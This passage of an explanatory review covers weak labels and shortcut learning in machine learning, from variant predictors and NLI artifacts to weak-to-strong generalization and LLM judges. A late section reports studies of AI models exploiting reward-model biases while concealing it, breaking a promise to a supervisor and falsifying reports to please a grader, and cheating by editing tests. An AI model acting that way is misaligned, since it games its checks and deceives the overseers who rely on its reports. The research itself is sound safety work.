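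### Learning the gene instead of the variant

In some genes, nearly all the labelled variants are harmful, and in others nearly all are benign. Suppose a dataset has the same number of variants in each gene, and 90% of them are harmful in half the genes and 10% in the other half. A model that gives every variant in a gene the same score, high for the first half of the genes and low for the second, would have an AUROC of 0.90 across the dataset. Within any single gene its AUROC would be 0.5, and a doctor who already knows which gene is affected would learn nothing from it.

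Researchers have several ways to detect or prevent this:

- **Score each gene separately.** Knowing which gene a variant belongs to then gives no advantage.
- **Compare two kinds of test set.** *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* uses one set in which all of a protein's variants share a label, and another in which each protein has both kinds. A model that recognises genes will do much better on the first.
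- **Keep similar proteins together.** *From conservation scores to language models* describes grouping proteins by the similarity of their sequences, for example above 50%, and putting each whole group in either the training or the test data.

Labels that draw on earlier predictors remain a problem even when the genes are separated. To solve it, researchers can get independent labels from deep mutational scanning, in which they make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, for instance by how fast cells that depend on the protein grow.

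Livesey and Marsh compared 97 predictors with such measurements for 36 proteins. They excluded variants found in ClinVar or gnomAD, a database of variants from the general population, and scored the predictors separately on each protein. They then tested 83 of the predictors on clinical labels, assuming gnomAD variants were benign unless someone had classified them as harmful. In both tests, they ranked predictors by how often each outperformed the others in pairwise comparisons.

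For predictors that had used no human variant data, win rates on the clinical labels and on the laboratory measurements had a correlation of 0.978. For those trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.839, and these predictors tended to do relatively better on the clinical test. SNPred, for example, came first on the clinical labels but 13th on the laboratory measurements.

Livesey and Marsh attribute this difference to circularity. Circularity probably explains much of it, because they did not remove the predictors' training variants from the clinical test. But training on clinical labels could also teach a predictor something real about disease that a cell-growth experiment misses, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The choice of laboratory labels was not entirely independent of the predictors either, because when a protein had several sets of measurements, Livesey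 and Marsh kept the one that agreed best with the typical predictor. This may favour predictors that resemble the majority.

Molecular models trained on weak labels can still perform well. AlphaMissense, which used allele frequencies as weak labels in training, came second in the laboratory test. It also learned from protein sequences and structures, so the weak labels may explain only part of its success.

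Testing on recently classified variants ensures that a predictor has not memorised their labels. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* excluded variants that were labelled in the main databases before a prediction challenge closed. But it warns that laboratories now give predictors more weight when classifying variants, so the newest labels may be the most circular.

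### Supervision drift in a CRISPR experiment

A model can also fail because the relationship between its inputs and the weak label changes. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this *supervision drift*. For inputs x, a weak label y and two contexts c and c′, it means that

P(y given x, c) ≠ P(y given x, c′).

The team studied human cells containing Cas13d, a CRISPR enzyme that cuts RNA. Researchers direct the enzyme with short "guide" molecules and want to know how effectively it reduces each RNA. Nobody had measured this directly, so they used a weak label, the change in each RNA transcript's abundance between day 2 and day 7 in the HEK293FT cell line. The inputs were the transcript's abundance and its rank within the sample. Each of the 251,955 transcripts kept the same label throughout the main experiments,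 and only the sample that supplied the inputs changed. The table shows the results for ridge regression, a form of linear regression.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| K562 (another cell line), day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 |
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 |

The paper also gives about 0.45 for both measures across cell lines, but a more flexible model's results (0.340 and 0.393) are closer to those in the table. That model failed across time too, with an R² of −0.155, which means that predicting the average label for every transcript would have been more accurate.

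Since the labels stayed the same, the relationship between the inputs and the labels must have changed. Abundance had a rank correlation of −0.468 with the label on day 2, so abundant transcripts tended to decline afterwards, but the correlation was −0.001 on day 7. A model that had learned the day 2 relationship perfectly would have failed on day 7 whether that relationship was real biology or a product of the labelling. The failure therefore isn't evidence of a shortcut. To show one, the researchers would need independent measurements of how well the guides worked.

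The way they made the label is a better reason to suspect a shortcut, because it includes the day 2 abundance that the model receives as an input. Let x₂ and x₇ be a transcript's abundance on the two days, with a correlation of r between them, and suppose that the label is simply x₇ − x₂. If the day 7 values have r times the spread of the day 2 values, then

correlation between x₂ and the label = −√(1 − r²)

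correlation between x₇ and the label = 0.

When r is 0.88, the first correlation is about −0.47. Subtraction alone could therefore produce both correlations the team observed, even if the guides had no effect. Measurement error is part of the reason, because a transcript whose day 2 reading is too high by chance will appear to decline by day 7.

Shoeibi and colleagues argue that leakage would have raised the day 7 score. But a model that exploited the day 2 reading's contribution to the label would do well on day 2 and fail on day 7, as theirs did. When they recomputed the labels so that no test transcript contributed to its own label, R² fell to 0.051 within HEK293FT on day 2 and to −0.227 across cell lines, which was worse than the 0.006 across time. They consider this the same overall pattern, but the model no longer had partial success across cell lines.

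The cause of the drift is also uncertain. The day 2 samples contained messenger RNA, while the day 7 sample contained total RNA and had about a seventh as many sequencing reads. The change in laboratory method could therefore account for some or all of the apparent change over time. A second day 2 sample would help test for the shortcut. If the researchers calculated the labels from one sample and took the inputs from the other, the labels would no longer contain the inputs' chance errors.

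## What changes when people or language models supply the labels?

A person who labels comments as abusive, or a language model that decides which of two answers is better, follows no written rule comparable to a physicist's mass window or DUD-E's procedure for choosing decoys. Developers can ask the person or model for reasons, but those reasons may leave out whatever determined the label, so developers have no single feature to remove.

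What they can do is find cases on which the judge errs predictably and check whether the trained model repeats the errors. Suppose that a judge gives yes-or-no labels to 1,000 test cases and gets 700 right. A model trained on the judge's labels agrees with the judge on 640 of those 700 and on 140 of the other 300. It then agrees with the judge on 780 cases and is right on 800. In general, if a is the judge's accuracy and e is the share of the judge's errors that the model repeats,

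agreement − accuracy = (1 − a)(2e − 1).

A model's agreement with its judge therefore exceeds its accuracy only if the model repeats more than half of the judge's errors. Some repeated errors will not come from copying, because some cases are hard for any model. If a similar model trained on true labels also made 100 of the judge's 300 errors, only about 40 of the first model's 140 repeated errors would suggest copying.

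### When annotators write the examples

In many language datasets, people write the inputs as well as the labels. To make SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses described earlier, crowd workers read a caption and wrote a hypothesis to fit each of the three labels. Because the workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, any habit in how they wrote, for example, false statements becomes a clue to the label in the input.

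In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) looked for such clues in ten datasets by training models on the hypotheses alone. The table includes five of these datasets.

| Dataset | How its creators made it | Hypothesis only | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
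| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Software converted an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The hypothesis-only model improved most over always giving the most common label on datasets where workers had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets with ready-made pairs, it learned only to give the most common label. But having software write the sentences does not prevent shortcuts, since the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of 80.6% on SPR.

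Poliak and colleagues also looked for individual words that predict the label. For each word, they calculated what share of the hypotheses containing it had each label. A word that occurs only once always scores 100% for one label, so this check needs a minimum number of occurrences.

Researchers still train these baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one in a method for making a full model depend less on the clues. But the baseline shows only that the clues exist. The edited premises described earlier showed that a full model can still use the premise when the clues are available.

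### Holding out the annotator

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models depend on who wrote the examples. They used MultiNLI and two smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, all of which record who wrote each example. A few people had written most of the questions in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

They first gave a BERT model the writer's identity as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but were below 0.5 for MultiNLI.

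Geva and colleagues then removed all of a writer's examples from training and tested the model on those examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Five groups of occasional writers | Five most productive writers, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3 to −12.4 | −13.5 to +8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 | −3.8 to +7.7 |
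| MultiNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 | −3.0 to +4.6 |

The OpenBookQA groups contained about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but all five fell by at least 12 points.

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the held-out person writes hard questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of each productive writer's examples back into training, while keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just hard, seeing a few more of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed for MultiNLI. They conclude that the first two datasets have an annotator bias, while the differences in MultiNLI mostly reflect difficulty. The test can't fully separate a person's style from their subject matter, though, because training on someone's questions about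 magnets would also make their other questions about magnets easier.

When several people or models labelled the data, developers can run the same test by training on labels from some annotators and scoring against labels from the others. The test will miss any habit that all the annotators share. For example, if every storm surveyor overlooks damage far from a road, the held-out surveyor's labels will also omit that damage.

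### A weaker model as the judge

Replacing the human judge with a small language model makes experiments much easier, because researchers can choose tasks with known answers and count the judge's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those weak labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was

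share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the accuracy gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

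The students repeated some of their supervisors' errors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the real students often agreed noticeably more than that. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels.

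Burns and colleagues also varied how easily the student could copy its supervisors' errors. In one experiment, the supervisors used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their predictions exactly. It improved on them very little. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with random flips at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

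In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence that stated the supervisor's answer as an opinion. This is the text equivalent of giving the storm model reflectivity. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

Human judges could be closer to this extreme than small models are. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than another model's errors.

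### Which errors get through

Later work has tried to predict which of a supervisor's errors a student will inherit. For linear students trained with squared error, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that what matters is how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent. In the simplest case, the student learns everything it can represent and nothing else, and

student's error = part of the target it can't represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent,

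with each part measured as an average square. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression, in which the student inherits the teacher's error one for one in the patterns it learns and suppresses it elsewhere.

An example adapted from Li and Cai shows why this is hard to use in practice. It has three independent inputs, u, z and v, each 1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The table gives average squared errors for two possible targets.

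| True target | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training on these labels is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second. But the inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both, so developers need some independent labels to determine which case they are in, however much unlabelled data they have. Li and Cai's results don't cover fine-tuning all the weights of a language model, where the student's response to its labels isn't linear.

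A supervisor may also have learned a shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of photographs in which cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. Animals against an unusual background form a minority group. In their regression model, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if this group's share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to outperform the supervisor however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Giving the student a better-balanced set of photographs than the supervisor had could therefore reduce the student's advantage.

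A student doesn't have to be more capable than its teacher to outperform it, either. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), both are the same kind of linear model, and the number of weak labels is enough to produce the effect.

### Language models as annotators

Developers now often use a large language model as the judge, as the tribunal study did when it took its training labels from DeepSeek. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what happens when the model that supplies the labels makes the same mistakes as the model that learns from them. They started from an existing measure of shared mistakes. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

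E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of cases. If the observed share is O, the measure is (O − E)/(1 − E). Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of cases by chance, so a match on 94% gives a score of 0.67. Goel and colleagues' own version also uses the models' probabilities, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In 180 runs covering 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students trained on weaker models' labels gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. This correlation could partly reflect other differences between the tasks, but it makes sense that a supervisor can't correct mistakes it shares with the student.

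Shared mistakes also affect testing. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

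If a developer trains a classifier on one language model's labels and tests it on another's, the test labels may contain many of the same errors as the training labels. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so using a different model to label the test set helps less as models improve. Labels from physical measurements or checkable answers avoid this problem.

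### Reward models and long answers

A reward model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses a rater would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. The raters' choices are weak labels for which response is better. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) examined four sets of these choices, two made by people and two by GPT-4. In all four, the preferred responses were longer on average.

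They also tested a rule that picks the longer response and abstains when length gives too little guidance. When the rule voted, it matched 70% of choices on MT-Bench, where most raters were graduate students, but only 52% on the much larger HH-RLHF dataset, where crowd workers chose the more helpful and less harmful response. The rule works as a shortcut-only model, so length could be a useful shortcut for a reward model trained on the first dataset but would be nearly useless on the second.

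This doesn't show that a trained reward model relies on length, and longer answers may often be better. Singhal and colleagues (2023), cited by Hauptvogel and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They found that most of the improvement in reward came from responses getting longer. Developers could test their own reward model on questions with checkable answers, using pairs in which the short response is right and the long one is wrong. If the model often preferred the wrong answer in those pairs but rarely did when the lengths were equal, it would probably be relying on length.

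Tests for dependence on the labelling mechanism need a positive control, meaning a model known to have that dependence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it does so. Researchers can use it to check whether their methods detect a dependence they know is there.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

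In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is the labelling mechanism. A capable model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to infer what the grader rewards and do that. The two strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

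Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by creating a conflict. They fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which state that the grader rewards one thing and that users or the developer's leadership prefer the opposite. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is a behaviour, such as using double quotation marks in code, then

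grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users' opposing one. If users were not described as having the opposite preference, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

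The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

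In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its assignment only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The result also fits the earlier finding that lying is among the features a classifier is least likely to rely on when a more conspicuous feature predicts the label equally well.

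The method passed most of its checks on models trained to please a known party. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model was trained to please. On the other three tests, the gaps for the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Learning to cheat raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

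This is a conflict-case test, since it compares the model's behaviour when the labelling mechanism and the intended target disagree. A storm developer would run such a test by finding storms on which the rule and the damage survey disagree, without changing the classifier. Højmark and colleagues instead use the same task and change the model's beliefs through fine-tuning, so they measure a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. They did not broadly check whether the fine-tuning had other effects. A later checkpoint might also absorb the documents better, which could explain the rise, but they examined this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for it.

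The researchers had good reason to accept that drawback because a language model, unlike a storm classifier, can recognise a test. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the users or developers.

If the weather service replaced its 60 dBZ threshold with a new rule, a classifier that had copied the threshold would go on applying it, whereas a model that tracks its grader would switch as soon as it had information about the new rule. Adding conflict cases to the second model's training might not stop it from tracking the grader, because a model that correctly predicted which answers the grader would reward in those cases would score just as well as an honest one.

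## What can be done when a model fails these tests?

If developers know the labelling rule, they can withhold the rule's inputs from the model. If they have several rules, they can look for what the rules have in common. If they have some independent labels, they can train on those directly.

### Hiding the rule from the model

The simplest fix is to remove the rule's inputs and retrain, which the storm model's developers have already done as a diagnostic. If an input is too useful to remove, developers can instead train the network to discard that input's information about the label, as physicists do with mass.

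Both approaches require a list of suspect inputs. Dong and colleagues, who improved a text classifier by deleting the seed words behind its labels, also tried deleting words at random, for developers who no longer have the list. Suppose a document contains s seed words and c other words that indicate its true topic. If they delete each word with probability p, the chance that every seed word goes and at least one useful word survives is

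pˢ(1 − pᶜ).

Dong and colleagues assume that a typical newsgroup post has one seed word and about 140 useful ones. The best deletion rate is then 96.5%: deleting that share of the words at random removes the seed word and leaves at least one useful word 96% of the time. For a film review with 13 useful words, the best rate is 82%, which achieves this only 76% of the time.

Random deletion did better than deleting the seed words on three of five datasets. Deleting other words but always keeping the seed words gave much worse results, so losing the seed words was an important part of the benefit. Random deletion gave no significant improvement when the labels came from a language model's similarity measure instead of keywords.

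Removing a rule's inputs can also discard useful evidence. Sam and Kolter (2023), in *Losses over Labels*, instead penalise a model for giving the rules' keywords too little weight. With only 100 unlabelled training texts, their method was the most accurate on all five datasets. On news topics it scored 63.2%, against 54.7% for the next best method. With the full training sets it came first on three of the five, and its lead on news topics shrank to 0.7 points. Developers with very little data may therefore lose more than they gain by hiding the rule's inputs.

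### Labelling from one source and predicting from another

Developers can also apply the rules to one kind of data and train the model on another. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (2019), clinicians write rules for text reports, and the resulting labels are used to train a model that receives only the medical images. In every application tested, this approach matched or outperformed months of hand-labelling by physicians.

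The method's guarantee requires the rules to be sufficiently independent of one another, which developers can check with a statistical test. But comparing the rules can't show whether their errors are related to the image. For example, when an X-ray shows a chest drain, doctors have often already found the patient's collapsed lung, and the report will probably mention it. A model could learn to recognise the drain without receiving the report.

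The storm developers could apply their rules to written reports from the public and give the model only weather measurements. Reports are more common where more people live, so the developers should also withhold the storm's location from the model.

### Separating the class from the rule

With several rules for each class, developers can try to separate what the rules share from what is peculiar to each. Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022), in *SepLL*, do this with a network that learns to predict which rules match a text:

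1. A pretrained language model turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. Two small networks read that list. The class path produces one score for each class, and the rule path produces one score for each rule.
3. The model adds each class score to the scores of all the rules that vote for that class.
4. Training compares the combined scores with the rules that actually matched.
5. To classify a new text, the developers ignore the rule path and choose the class with the highest class score.

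The combined score for a rule is therefore

score of the class it votes for + the rule's own score.

Training on these sums doesn't determine how much of each comes from the class score and how much from the rule score. Raising a class score by 1 and lowering the score of each of its rules by 1 leaves the sums unchanged, and the rule path could even produce them by itself. Stephan and colleagues use three measures to prevent this. They add a penalty that shrinks the rule path. When one rule matches, they sometimes treat others for the same class as matching too. They also train on texts that no rule matches, with a target that gives every rule an equal share.

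On eight datasets from the WRENCH benchmark, SepLL averaged 83.1, compared with 77.7 for a standard classifier trained on the rules' majority vote. More than 90% of the gain came from two datasets, one on types of question and the other on marriages mentioned in the news. Without the three measures, SepLL averaged 80.9. Adding COSINE, a method in which a classifier retrains on its own confident predictions, to both systems reduced SepLL's advantage over majority voting to one point.

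KnowMAN, an earlier method, trains a network to remove information about which rule matched. It averaged only 72.3 in the same tests, possibly because each rule votes for a single class, so removing all information about the rule also means removing information about the class.

Stephan and colleagues also measured how well SepLL had memorised the rules by using each path to predict which rules match a new text. They counted a rule as a predicted match if it got more than four times an equal share of the probability. The F1 was 91.9 for the rule path, 88.5 for the class path and 92.2 for both together. They conclude that the class path still contains much of the information needed to predict matches, which would mean that the separation was only partial.

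The class path's score is weak evidence for this. The class path gives all the rules for a class the same score, so none of them can reach the threshold unless that class has fewer than a quarter of the rules. If F1 is averaged over matches and non-matches, weighted by how common each is, a predictor that never predicts a match and has accuracy A gets an F1 of 2A²/(1 + A). The class path's F1 equals this value to within rounding on six of the eight datasets. On IMDb, for instance, an accuracy of 86.9% gives an F1 of 80.8. A better test would take texts of the same true class and check whether their class scores can be used to predict which rule matched.

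The team also scored SepLL on texts that no rule matches, which are ambiguous cases.

| Dataset | No rule matches | One rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp), accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| News topics (AGNews), accuracy | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| Marriages in the news (Spouse), F1 | 22.1 | 49.5 |

SepLL can classify many texts that its rules can't. But Stephan and colleagues don't report an ordinary classifier's scores on the same texts, so separating the paths may not be why SepLL can classify them.

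No method of this kind can correct a mistake that all the rules share. If every storm rule used the radar echo, they would all mislabel dry microbursts, and SepLL would learn that mistake as part of the class. The same applies to *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2023), which uses cross-validation to re-estimate which class each rule indicates. The weather service has only one rule, so it would first have to write others based on different evidence, such as power cuts.

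### Are weak labels worth having?

If developers can get some independent labels, they may not need the weak ones. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested several elaborate methods for training on weak labels on eight language datasets from WRENCH. The methods trained on weak labels but used independent labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues made those choices with weak labels instead, every method barely outperformed the labelling rules.

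A model fine-tuned on the independent labels alone did worse than COSINE when there were fewer than five labels per class. With ten per class, it did better on three of the four text classification datasets. For tagging names in text, it needed between 50 and 400 labelled sentences to overtake COSINE.

Developers can also train a model on the weak labels first and then continue on the independent ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this sequence did about as well as the elaborate methods. With 50 independent labels per class, or 500 sentences for tagging names, starting with weak labels added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

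Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that these datasets are too easy. Their benchmark has more classes, rarer classes and tasks that need expert knowledge. For each dataset, they looked for the crossover point, the number of independent labels at which training on those labels alone matches methods that also use weak labels. The table shows some of their results.

| Dataset | Independent labels | Trained on those alone | Trained on weak labels first |
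|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' questions, 77 classes | 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| Product reviews, 31 classes | about 1,450 | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Chemical relations, 10 classes | 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| | 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes (macro-F1) | 200 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

On four of six older datasets, the crossover came before 200 labels. On the bank questions and product reviews it came after 1,000, and on the contract terms it did not occur within the 200 labels available. Better rules also delayed it. For chemical relations, Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the rules' labels from 55% to 63%, and the crossover, measured by macro-F1, moved from about 800 labels to 1,600.

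The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues count labels per class, while Zhang and colleagues count the total, and 1,000 labels spread over 77 classes is only 13 per class. The comparison also leaves out the 250 labelled examples that people used to write the rules for the bank questions. With those rules and another 250 independent labels, the model was 75.2% accurate, the same as a model trained on 500 independent labels alone. The benefit can also be small even when the crossover comes late. For the product reviews, weak labels added 0.7 points at 1,450 labels.

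The case for weak labels is stronger when some classes are rare. More than 90% of the contract sentences belong to one class, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Running rules over thousands of unlabelled sentences can find more. Rules can also be reused. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, applied only existing English rules, and got crossovers above 1,000 labels.

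If developers do combine the two, they should choose the independent labels carefully. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of these labels that agreed with the weak labels. Performance was best when around half agreed, and it fell substantially when more than about 70% did. In the original storm survey, 84% of the labelled storms agreed with the rule, so a random sample would contain too few conflict cases. The weather service should therefore survey extra storms where it suspects the rule is wrong, such as those with weak echoes and very dry air near the ground.

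### When weak labels make a good model worse

Weak labels can do harm once developers have enough independent labels. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label three sets of medical images. They trained smaller classifiers on a mixture of these weak labels and experts' labels. The weak labels began to do harm at about 100 expert labels for tissue slides, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays.

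The tissue classifier had an AUROC of 0.970 when trained on 5,000 expert labels. Adding 50,000 weak labels lowered it to 0.874. Part of the drop may come from pooling the labels, where the weak ones outnumbered the expert ones ten to one. Zhang and colleagues trained on the independent labels last and saw no comparable drop.

Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's errors on the tissue slides with random ones at the same rate of 27%. With 1,000 expert labels, the classifier's AUROC was 0.958 with random errors and 0.854 with BiomedCLIP's. But on chest X-rays, random errors hurt the classifier more than BiomedCLIP's did. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, flipping 28% of the labels leaves about 7 true positives and 280 false ones. BiomedCLIP's labels were more informative than that, even though they distinguished only normal from abnormal images.

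Xu and colleagues suggest deciding whether to add weak labels by comparing a model trained only on expert labels with one trained almost entirely on weak labels, using the same held-out expert labels. If the first model is at least as good, developers should leave the weak labels out. This comparison correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 settings, but it can fail when the two scores are close. With one rewording of BiomedCLIP's instructions, the model trained mostly on weak labels scored slightly higher, yet adding weak labels lowered the AUROC by 0.05. In such cases, it is safer to train a model on both kinds of label and test it.

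### Why the repaired model needs new test cases

Steinmann and colleagues report that researchers typically evaluate a repair by measuring accuracy on data without the original shortcut. This test can miss a model that has swapped one shortcut for another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this "Whac-a-Mole" effect in models trained on examples edited to change a suspected shortcut without changing the correct label. A complete set of such edits would make the model depend only on the real evidence, but in practice the edits cover only some of the shortcuts.

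If the repaired storm model relied on hail size, for instance, comparing it with a reflectivity-only model could wrongly suggest that it had learned something about wind. The developers would therefore need to compare it with a new shortcut-only model that uses hail size.

They also need storms that played no part in choosing the repair. Suppose they try 20 versions of the model, each of which would get 70% of ambiguous storms right in the long run, and test them all on the same 200 storms. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best score will on average be about

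0.70 + 1.87 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.76,

where 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The apparent six-point improvement is entirely due to chance, and the winner would fall back to about 70% on new storms. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but developers who adjust each version after looking at the last result can make it larger.

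Using labels only to choose between models can therefore amount to training on them, which helps explain why the methods Zhu and colleagues tested depended so heavily on the labels used for selection.

The weather service could divide its surveyed ambiguous storms into two groups, one for comparing repairs and one to use only once, on the final model. Storms from the same day should stay together. If the developers train on independent labels for ambiguous storms, they can no longer use those storms as a test. If they lower the labelling rule's upper threshold from 60 to 55 dBZ, storms between those values also become labelled training cases, and the developers need new test storms from the narrower gap that remains.
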